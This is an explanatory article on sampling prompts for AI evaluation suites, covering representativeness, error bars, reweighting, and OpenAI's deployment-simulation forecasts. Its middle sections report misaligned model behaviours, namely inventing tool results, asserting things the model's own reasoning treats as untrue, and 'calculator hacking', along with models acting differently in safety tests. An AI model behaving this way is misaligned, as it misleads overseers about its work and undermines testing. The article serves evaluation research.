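# Diverse or representative: how to choose the prompts in an AI evaluation suite

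## What an evaluation suite samples and what it is meant to measure

An evaluation suite is a fixed set of prompts on which developers or outside testers run an AI model and grade its answers. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A prompt is whatever a user sends to the model, such as a question, an instruction, or a page of code with a description of the problem. The number of possible prompts has no practical limit, and running and grading each one costs money. A single pass of one model through HELM, a large public collection of tests, can cost $9,337 in usage fees. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) cites this figure from HELM's developers. Testers therefore choose a few hundred or a few thousand prompts and treat the results as evidence about the rest.

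There are two broad ways to choose prompts. Representative sampling picks prompts so that their results estimate the results for a named population, usually the prompts that real users send. Diversity sampling picks prompts that differ from one another, regardless of how often users send each kind. For a general chatbot, a representative suite would consist mostly of routine requests for writing help, while a diverse suite would include only one or two of those, along with prompts such as a tax question in Tagalog and a message from someone in despair.

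The prompts come from a prompt pool, the large collection available to the tester, which may contain logged conversations, exam questions, or prompts that another model wrote. The pool can differ greatly from the deployment distribution, which is how often each kind of prompt occurs once the model is in real use. Logs from one product in one spring leave out next year's users, and exam questions don't come from users. A random sample from a pool supports conclusions about that pool, but whether those conclusions apply beyond it depends on how it was built.

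Each response then goes to a grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model. Kawano and colleagues separate verifiable tasks, where a program can compare the answer with a known one, from open-ended tasks, where the best standard is often human judgement. The failure rate is the share of responses that the grader marks as bad. A stricter grader produces a higher failure rate from the same responses, so two ways of choosing prompts should be compared using the same grader.

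Diversity sampling also needs a way to tell which prompts are alike. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings to search more than 20 collections of benchmarks, the published suites that developers use to compare models. Changing the search from programming in Python to programming in Go sharply reduced the number of matching prompts. A published score for "programming" may therefore mostly measure programming in Python.

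### Three questions

People use evaluation suites, often the same one, to answer three different questions: how often a model fails in use, whether it has any serious failures, and which of two models is better.

The answer to the first question is an average over the deployment distribution, with each kind of prompt weighted by how often users send it. A single example can answer the second question. One transcript in which a model encourages a suicidal user is enough, however the tester found the prompt. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) makes the general point that a small, unrepresentative subset can refute the claim that something is absent but supports no further inference about the whole population. A suite that finds no failures does not prove that none exist, and how much reassurance it gives depends on which prompts the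 tester tried. For the third question, only the difference between two models' scores matters, so an error that shifts both equally does no harm.

Some official programmes already split their work in a similar way. ARIA, a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has three layers. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes them as testing models against their advertised performance, red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour) and field testing with human users in realistic settings.

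A fictional example shows how much the answers can differ. A chatbot receives four kinds of traffic, and its operator must choose between two models.

| Kind of prompt | Share of traffic | Failure rate, model A | Failure rate, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 60% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Coding | 30% | 2% | 2% |
| Health advice | 9.9% | 3% | 3% |
| Personal crisis | 0.1% | 20% | 5% |
| All traffic, usage-weighted | 100% | 1.52% | 1.80% |

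Model A's overall failure rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.099 × 3% + 0.001 × 20%, or 1.52%, which makes it the better model by that measure. But A fails one crisis prompt in five, four times B's rate. Those failures add only 0.02 percentage points to A's total, and if A failed every crisis prompt, its overall rate would still be only 1.60%, below B's. An operator who asked the first question would choose A, and one who worried about the second would have good reason to choose B. The third question has no answer until somebody fixes the weights, since B does better if the four kinds of prompt count equally.

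### What "representative" has meant

Statisticians have argued over what "representative" means since the 1890s, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær proposed that a partial survey could stand in for a full count. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, finds two ideas of a good sample in Kiær's work. The first is a sample produced by a rational procedure that leaves no room for the surveyor's preferences. The second is a miniature of the population, with the same proportions of everything that matters. A sample can fit one idea without fitting the other. A fair draw may, by bad luck, have different proportions from the population, and a sample matched by hand on age and income may differ from the population in ways that nobody measured.

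Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper shifted the prevailing idea of representativeness towards procedure. According to *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021), Neyman applied the word "representative" to the sampling method rather than the sample. Members of the population may have unequal chances of selection, as long as the sampler knows those chances and corrects for them. A representative method can therefore produce a sample that looks nothing like the population.

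In everyday use, "representative" has several meanings. William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on the term in 1979 and 1980, starting with *Representative sampling* (1979), a study of how non-scientific writers used it. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard list the six meanings that Kruskal and Mosteller found: an unsupported claim that the data are good, the absence of selective forces, a miniature of the population, a typical or ideal case, coverage of the population's variety, and a vague term that the writer makes precise later.

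The miniature and coverage meanings conflict most in the choice of prompts. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard nickname them the model train set and Noah's Ark. A miniature keeps the population's proportions, which can be checked by measuring the distance between the sample's distribution and the population's. Coverage requires at least one member of every relevant group, in any proportion, and can be assessed with a measure of diversity such as Shannon entropy, −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of the sample in group i and log is the natural logarithm. A suite that copied the proportions of the chatbot's traffic would have an entropy of 0.90. A suite with a quarter of its prompts in each group would have an entropy of 1.39, the maximum for four groups, but would badly misstate those proportions.

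Dataset builders mostly mean coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard examined 108 papers that introduced new datasets in a special track of the 2021 machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and found the coverage meaning in 61.1% and the miniature meaning in 13.9%. The datasets included ones for training as well as testing.

Representative sampling, in Neyman's precise sense, requires a specified population, a known and nonzero chance of selection for every prompt in it, and an average that corrects for unequal chances. Diversity sampling favours sets of prompts that score high on some measure of dissimilarity, and that measure does not depend on how often each kind of prompt occurs in real use.

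A description of the population has to include its unit, such as users or messages. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has estimated that signs of mental health problems such as psychosis or mania occur in about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, according to heise's *ChatGPT*, a news report on the company's figures. Such signs would appear about seven times as often in a representative sample of users as in a representative sample of messages. A sample of whole conversations might give a third figure. A tester can also represent topics, with the same number of prompts for each subject, or harms, with prompts for each kind of damage a model could do. The population is then a list that somebody wrote, and the suite will lack whatever the list left out. Chasalow and Levy end their history of the term "representative" by advising that it "can rarely stand alone".

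### The standard error, and what it leaves out

Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently at random and observes a failure rate p. The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly how far the observed rate tends to differ from the true one by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting it next to every score and computes a 95% confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

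With 1,000 prompts from the chatbot's traffic, a measured rate of 1.52% has a standard error of 0.39 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 2.3%, which includes B's 1.80%. If each model had its own random set of prompts, the tester would need roughly 15,000 per model before the expected gap between A and B exceeded 1.96 standard errors. Running both models on the same prompts reduces the number needed, because some of the sampling error then affects both scores and cancels. By Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance of the difference when the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. Published rankings often depend on gaps too small for their sample. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking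 were not statistically significant.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Many suites violate this assumption because they include several questions about one passage or translations of one question into many languages. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller calculated that the correct standard error was about three times the one the formula gives.

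A suite's score can be used to estimate two kinds of accuracy. In the NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the suite, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because another draw from that universe would have produced different questions. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Predicting behaviour in deployment requires an estimate of generalized accuracy for a universe of questions that resembles deployment.

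The most serious limit of the standard error is that it doesn't account for where the prompts came from. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* surveyed more than 10 million Americans about the presidential election, received 2.4 million replies and forecast that Alf Landon would win with 57% of the vote. Franklin Roosevelt won with 62%. The large sample did not correct for its bias, which textbooks blame on mailing lists that favoured the wealthy. Zhao notes a rival explanation, that those who replied differed from those who did not.

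Kawano and colleagues reproduced the effect with AI conversations. They used PRISM, a dataset in which users rated every response for satisfaction, and drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to be included as the others. Then they averaged the ratings as if every response had been equally likely to be included. The error did not shrink as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. This happened even though the selection bias was slight. With 5% of the responses in the sample, the correlation between selection and rating was only 0.029. This kind of bias can easily arise in a real product, where conversations are often chosen for human grading because of complaints or flags.

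### Inclusion probability and the reweighted average

A tilted draw does no harm to the average if the tester knows the tilt. The inclusion probability of a prompt, written πᵢ, is its chance of ending up in the suite. Let yᵢ be 1 if the model fails on prompt i and 0 if it does not, and let N be the number of prompts in the pool. The reweighted average, which statisticians call the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, is

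(1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

with the sum running over the prompts in the suite. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, explain the weight 1/πᵢ as the number of population members for which the sampled one stands. A prompt with a 1 in 10 chance of selection stands for ten: itself and nine like it that the draw passed over. Over repeated draws, the estimator's average equals the true rate in the pool.

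A pool of 100,000 prompts in the proportions of the chatbot's traffic contains 100 crisis prompts. A proportional suite of about 1,000 would contain one of them on average, too few to measure how well a model handles crises. So the tester draws 50 crisis prompts at random, along with 600 on writing, 300 on coding and 100 on health. Suppose model A fails at exactly the rates in the table.

| Kind of prompt | In pool | In suite | Each stands for | Failures in suite | Failures after weighting |
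|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 60,000 | 600 | 100 | 6 | 600 |
| Coding | 30,000 | 300 | 100 | 6 | 600 |
| Health advice | 9,900 | 100 | 99 | 3 | 297 |
| Personal crisis | 100 | 50 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

The raw failure rate is 25 in 1,050 prompts, or 2.4%, which overstates how often users encounter failures. The weighted total is 1,517 failures in 100,000, which gives the correct rate of 1.52%, and the tester also has 50 crisis responses to read. How best to divide the prompts among the groups is a separate problem, because one failure with a weight of 100 changes the estimate a lot.

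Platforms use the same correction to monitor live traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system in which a machine-learned score sets each item's chance of selection. The paper reports that an outdated score can widen the confidence intervals rather than bias the estimate, because the weights still correct for the unequal chances of selection.

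The method requires every member of the population to have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot make up for prompts that could never be selected. Dagdoug and Haziza give the example of a web survey that misses households without internet access. A privacy filter might cause the same problem in a prompt pool by removing every conversation about self-harm before the tester sees the data.

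Zhao doubts that the way a sample was drawn matters as much as Neyman held. Zhao argues that social scientists can rarely draw a truly random sample and would do better to judge a sample by its balance on the relevant features, however they obtained it. Kawano and colleagues reply, in effect, that such judgements rest on assumptions about selection that the labelled data cannot confirm. Random sampling is easier for testers of AI models than for survey takers because prompts are not lost to non-response. Once testers have a pool of prompts, drawing from it at random takes no extra work. Zhao's argument applies more strongly to the earlier step of assembling the pool, where testers often have no random draw from deployment traffic and must argue that the pool resembles it.

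### How published benchmarks choose their items

Most benchmark makers use no random sampling. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. They treat a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and recorded how the makers chose them. Many makers combined several methods.

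| Method | Used at least in part | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: define the range of tasks, then pick items strategically within it | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: keep every item that meets stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience: take data that are readily available | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Random: define the range of tasks, then draw at random | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The 39.3% figure for convenience sampling adds two groups from the paper's results, the 12.3% that relied on it exclusively and the 27.0% that used it in part. The paper's recommendations give 27.0% as the total, so the true share could be that lower number. Targeted sampling, the most common method, is closer to seeking coverage than to reproducing a population in miniature. One of the reviewers' examples is a benchmark that collects news sources with differing opinions to test how well a model can combine them.

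Choosing prompts for convenience causes problems that are hard to see from a score. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that benchmark makers often reuse. Because the contest bars calculators, its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so success on AIME would not predict performance on larger numbers. Similar doubts apply to the "lite" versions of big suites, such as BIG-bench Lite, which keeps 24 of more than 200 tasks. Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, in *Metritocracy*, observe that people who cut suites down this way usually want a "representative" subset but rarely define the word.

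Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and fewer than one in ten consisted of complete real-world tasks. The review covers conference papers, so it misses suites that companies build and release on their own. Its categories also required judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Differences of a few percentage points between sampling methods are therefore not reliable, but the disagreement is unlikely to be large enough to change the finding that random sampling is uncommon.

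## Sampling prompts from real usage

A company whose chatbot is already in use can take prompts from its logs of what people ask. Sampling those logs at random is the most direct way to get a representative set. Turning the logged messages into a test still takes some work, because each message comes from a conversation that includes an older model's replies.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

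*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment simulation, a five-step method that OpenAI has begun to use before releasing a model.

1. Draw user turns uniformly at random from the product's recent traffic. A turn is one message in a conversation, so every eligible message has the same inclusion probability.
2. Keep the conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it. The part that remains, called the prefix, contains the user's earlier messages and the older model's replies.
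3. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
4. Grade the replies. An automated audit first looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The testers then fix a grading instruction for each kind and count how often it occurs. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

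Because the prompts are drawn uniformly, the failure rate needs no reweighting. Unlike most benchmark scores, a forecast of 16 failures per 100,000 replies is a prediction that could later be shown to be wrong.

The method covers only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Agents, which act through tools such as a code editor or a web browser, are harder to simulate. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI's researchers therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by the company's employees. They then asked a model to tell real continuations from simulated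 ones. It mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no extra resources. When the simulating model could use the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool results and read-only network services, the rate was 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

### OpenAI's forecasts for the GPT-5 series

The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and nine concern misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned. A GPT-5 model graded all the replies. The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

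For comparison they used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which also come from real traffic but were chosen because earlier models had failed on them. OpenAI publishes scores on them in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI cautions that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. The error rates might still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last.

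The challenging prompts predicted the direction of change less reliably than the random draw. The two methods can be compared directly in nine harmful-content categories over three releases. The real failure rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases, and deployment simulation predicted the direction in 12 of them, while the challenging prompts did so in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were in extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores could not move, and a suite of old failures has this problem in any category that every model passes. Without extremism, deployment simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10.

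The forecasts also gave actual rates. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's plainer account of the work, puts the median error at 1.5-fold, meaning that a real rate of 10 might have had a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. Some of the GPT-5.4 results show the range, in failures per 100,000 replies:

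| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

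In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. A forecast that assumed no change since GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of about three.

That simple assumption turned out to be hard to beat in general. The researchers scored each forecast rate p by how improbable it made the real outcome of K failures in N replies:

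−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N

Deployment simulation scored better (lower) than the previous model's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test gave no evidence of an overall advantage (p = 0.66). Common failures have the most effect on this average. The poor forecast for untrue statements of fact worsened it about as much as the good forecast for tool results improved it, and the forecast for calculator hacking worsened it further.

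Simulation gave a more accurate forecast than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. A developer would most want to know about those 11 categories, but nobody can identify them before release. The developer sees all 20 forecasts, some of which wrongly predict a change.

The team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before the team had seen any outcomes. The first set did not significantly beat either the previous rates (p = 0.64) or the challenging prompts (p = 0.13). In the final analysis, the advantage over challenging prompts has p = 0.047, but the team does not treat this result as confirmatory because it corrected two errors in the comparison figures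 after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections made the comparisons harder for its own method.

Simulation can also find failures that nobody thought to test for. The researchers know of one new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic over the period, calculator hacking, and report that their audit would have found it before GPT-5.1's release. This evidence is retrospective and covers only one behaviour, which was fairly common.

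OpenAI still uses both kinds of prompts. Its GPT-5.5 system card gives scores on challenging prompts and, separately, estimates from a sample that resembles production traffic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed test suites, monitoring and adversarial audits.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because users of the new model send different prompts, or because the test conditions differ from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by running GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own traffic as well as from GPT-5.2's.

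In a made-up example, GPT-5.4 fails 20 times per 100,000 in a simulation using old GPT-5.2 conversations, 25 times in a simulation using conversations from its own deployment, and 50 times in the real product. The two simulations differ only in their prompts, so the prompts account for the increase from 20 to 25, a factor of 1.25. The second simulation and the real product draw prompts from the same deployment, so the increase from 25 to 50, a factor of 2, must come from the test environment. Together, the two errors make the forecast from old conversations 2.5 times too low. The errors can also go in opposite directions and partly cancel, in which case a good forecast may be partly luck.

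In the real data, the test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a technical difference between the system that generated the test replies and the one that serves users, and have since fixed it. This is encouraging for the sampling itself, because it means that conversations from one model's users were a fairly good guide to those of the next, at least between releases a few months apart.

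Models also rarely mistake real prompts for a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as evaluations, against 98.9% to 100% for conventional suites, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It is less clear how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared agents in safety tests and in similar production situations, and found that all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The main harm of contrived prompts may therefore be that they lead models to guess their purpose wrongly.

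### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside testers cannot sample prompts from OpenAI's logs. The nearest public equivalent is WildChat, which contains one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its makers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to users who agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, and compared the failure rates with those in production.

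Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average of 2.44-fold, against 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. They also correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a respectable result for conversations that were two to three years old, but it may be partly because WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI models. Nobody has shown that the data predict failures equally well for other companies' products.

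Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. Ninety-five percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. That is precise enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but often too coarse to show whether a new release has doubled a failure rate. WildChat did reproduce GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in deployment, although the models in the original conversations did not show this behavior.

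Agentic failures were much harder to predict. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for six agentic categories, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. The exact figure is hard to interpret because the same article gives an average error of 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, including these six, so the 37-fold figure must come from a different way of averaging. A second measure, which allows for chance in small counts, also showed significantly larger errors for the six. The likely reason is that WildChat contains little agentic work. About 67% of the sampled conversations have at most two user turns, and 3% are only a greeting.

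Grading is also harder for external testers because they lack access to the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders could read. That reasoning helps in judging whether a model knew that a statement was false. Without it, the average error for misalignment categories on WildChat rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in the main study, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### Measuring the distance from deployment

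Forecasting failures and checking them later is the most direct test of whether a suite agrees with deployment, but it requires production data on the new model. A cheaper check compares the prompts alone. The tester sorts the suite and a sample of real traffic into the same categories and measures how far the proportions differ. A common measure is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ × Σ |pᵥ − qᵥ|

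Here pᵥ is the share of category v in the suite and qᵥ its share in deployment. The distance is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when the suite and deployment have no category in common. The sum is halved because any excess in one category is matched by shortfalls in others, and the sum counts both.

Take the fictional chatbot from the previous section, and a suite with equal numbers of all four kinds of prompts.

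| Kind of prompt | Share of traffic | Share of suite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 60% | 25% | 35 points |
| Coding | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| Health advice | 9.9% | 25% | 15.1 points |
| Personal crisis | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 points |

The differences add up to 80 points, so the distance is 0.40. To match the traffic, 40% of the suite would have to move to another category.

The total variation distance also limits how wrong an unweighted average can be. If the model fails on each kind of prompt equally often in the suite and in deployment, its overall failure rates in the two cannot differ by more than that distance. Model A would fail on 6.5% of the equal suite and 1.52% of real traffic, a gap of about 5 points, which is within the limit of 40.

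A small distance is weak evidence that a suite covers rare prompts. A suite with 60% writing, 30% coding, 10% health advice and no crisis prompts has a distance of 0.001. Even a random sample will usually differ somewhat from real usage by chance. If 20 categories are equally common, a random sample of 300 prompts will have a distance of about 0.10 on average. Evaluators therefore need to compare a measured distance with the distance expected by chance at the same sample size.

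### Benchmarks compared with real requests

In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to coding agents. They collected about 20,000 sessions from an online service in June and July 2026, of which 14,603 involved code. A language model labelled each session on six scales, such as the type of task, the technical field and the user's role. They labelled 1,531 tasks in the same way from three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model must fix reported problems in existing software projects.

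SWE-bench's distance from real coding requests ranged from 0.23 to 0.79, depending on the scale. Bug fixes made up 67.4% of the benchmark but 13.8% of the real coding requests that had a task label. Every labelled SWE-bench task counted as programming, compared with 53.1% of labelled real requests. The other real requests involved activities such as information retrieval.

These distances depend heavily on the labels. Nearly half the coding sessions had no task type, because they combined several aims or fitted no category, and the calculation treats "unassigned" as a separate category. This gives SWE-bench a distance of 0.72 on the broadest task scale. The published shares for labelled requests alone give 0.47, which is still far from real use. Finer categories also tend to produce larger distances. On the technical scales, SWE-bench's distance is 0.23 for broad fields and 0.53 for specific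 activities within them.

Trace2Eval builds a suite to match the traffic. The procedure turns each category's share into a target for 300 sessions, then repeatedly adds the session whose labels fill the largest remaining shortfalls. The suite's distances from the traffic were only 0.006 to 0.023. It therefore matches the traffic closely on the labels the algorithm used, but its sessions may not be typical in other respects. The suite is a miniature of the population, in the sense of the previous section, and not a random sample. The usual standard errors don't apply because the sessions have no inclusion probabilities.

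Five automated votes and some human review cut the 300 sessions to 129 by removing trivial edits, simple lookups, unclear requests and tasks whose files or services could not be rebuilt. The screening was meant to preserve the proportions, but the published distances describe the 300 candidates before screening. A suite without easy requests can have the right mix of topics and still overstate how often agents fail in practice.

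Safety benchmarks are even less like ordinary use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two popular collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of real chatbot conversations. Measured with embeddings, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.19 to one another and 0.055 to the real queries. A method based on word frequencies gave nearly the same figures. Some of this gap would probably appear for any benchmark on a single subject, since real queries cover many subjects.

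Kaur notes that the comparison covers only ordinary use, and that a benchmark of attacks could differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble what real attackers send. No large public collection of real attacks exists to check this. Unless we know how a benchmark's prompts relate to those in deployment, a clean result on the benchmark puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment. In the extreme case, a model could fail only on a kind of prompt that the benchmark almost never includes and users almost always send.

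Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, show how such a mismatch can affect scores. They tested a Warsaw University of Technology chatbot that answers students' questions by looking up faculty web pages and documents. A language model generated 1,851 questions from those documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and covered 165 sources, while the students' questions averaged 6.8 words and covered 53. The academic calendar alone accounted for a quarter of the students' questions that could be scored.

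The system found the right source among its top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, depending on its configuration, but for only 53% to 55% of the students' questions. Always returning the five most requested pages would have done as well on the students' questions as the best configuration did. The system still did far better on random samples of 165 generated questions, so the different sizes of the two sets do not explain the drop.

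The configuration with keyword search did best on the generated questions but fell slightly behind on the students' questions, at 52.7% against 54.5%. That difference is three questions out of 165, too small to show a real reversal. Still, keyword search brought no visible benefit to students and raised the response time from 1.57 to 2.70 seconds.

The score also excludes the 49% of student questions that no single document answered, because they required personal details or live information, or were too vague. The generated questions were all answerable because the generator started from the answers. A test built this way can't measure how the chatbot responds when it should decline to answer or refer the student to a person.

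### Where usage sampling breaks down

Some traffic never reaches the sample. OpenAI's study left out users who had not allowed their data to be used for improving models, temporary chats, employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, API traffic, the Codex coding tool, and all conversations with attached files. If a share e of all traffic is missing and the failure rate in the rest is p, the overall rate can lie anywhere from (1 − e)p to (1 − e)p + e. For example, if a fifth of the traffic is missing and the measured rate is 1%, the overall rate is between 0.8% and 20.8%. The sample cannot rule out the upper end of that range, although the true rate will rarely be near it.

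The check after release doesn't solve this problem, because Williams and colleagues applied the same exclusions to the production data. A forecast could match the measured rate perfectly and still be wrong about business customers or uploaded medical records. People who choose a private mode may also ask the most sensitive questions. WildChat has a similar gap, since its users knew their conversations would become public.

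Usage also changes over time. A university chatbot gets different questions in exam season, and a new tool or a news event can change what people ask within days. In OpenAI's data, the typical category varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of that. The researchers had sampled from long windows and later concluded that the most recent traffic would probably have been a better guide, though a long window protects better against seasonal swings. Shi and colleagues' approach for coding agents is to periodically draw a new suite from new traffic, which keeps the prompts current but makes scores from different editions harder to compare.

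Duplicate prompts add little information, but a representative sample should include them as often as users send them. If 3% of messages are greetings, 3% of the sample should be greetings too. Near-copies shrink the effective sample by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. In one of Kaur's examples, with groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 526 independent ones. Deleting the copies saves money, but the sample then represents distinct messages rather than all messages, so common requests are underweighted. Kucia and Gawlik removed duplicates from the students' questions, so their figures may understate how concentrated demand is. A tester can avoid underweighting common requests by keeping one copy of each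 prompt and a count of how often it occurred.

Sampling by message gives the most weight to the people who write the most. If nine users send 10 messages each and a tenth sends 110, the tenth user accounts for 55% of the messages. If the model fails on 10% of that person's messages and 1% of everyone else's, the failure rate is 5.95% per message but 1.9% for the average user. The per-message rate describes the workload. To estimate the per-user rate, which describes people's experience, the tester weights each sampled message by one over the number of messages its author sent.

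That calculation conflicts with privacy. OpenAI protected users by removing account identifiers before using the conversations, but this also hid which messages came from the same person. A company would have to attach the weights before removing the identifiers. The sampling schedule can also create unequal weights. Trace2Eval drew about the same number of sessions each day, so a session on a day with twice the usual traffic had about half the usual chance of selection.

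Privacy also limits who can do this kind of testing. A developer can replay its own logs but usually cannot publish them, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement or run a competitor's model on the same prompts. WildChat allows such comparisons, and its prompts produced a ranking of 11 models that agreed closely with the ranking from Petri, a tool that tests models on invented scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll want companies to collect newer conversations with consent, especially from agents, and to check them against their private data, which only the companies can do because they hold the production logs.

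Some failures will not appear in any sample of past traffic. OpenAI says its experiments can in practice detect only behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. Rarer ones require other methods, such as oversampling with a correction. Even a larger sample doesn't help with new uses. When a model gains the ability to make purchases or work unattended overnight, last month's logs contain no such requests, because the old model could not have carried them out. Williams and colleagues warn that their results across similar GPT-5 models do not show that the method would still work after such a large change in ability. For a new use, testers have to write the prompts themselves or ask future users what they would want, as Kucia and Gawlik did before their chatbot had any logs.

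## Stratified sampling and reweighting

Stratified sampling lets the tester control how many rare prompts end up in the suite, which a simple random draw leaves to chance. The tester divides the pool into non-overlapping groups, called strata, chooses how many prompts to take from each, and draws them at random.

Testers can divide prompts into strata by topic, language, harm category or user group. *TS-Neyman* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust sample sizes as results come in, also mentions dividing them by the model's confidence in its answers. Each prompt must belong to exactly one stratum, and the tester must know the size of every stratum. Combining several divisions soon produces too many strata. Ten topics, eight languages and three user groups make 240 strata, so a suite of 1,000 prompts would have about four in each.

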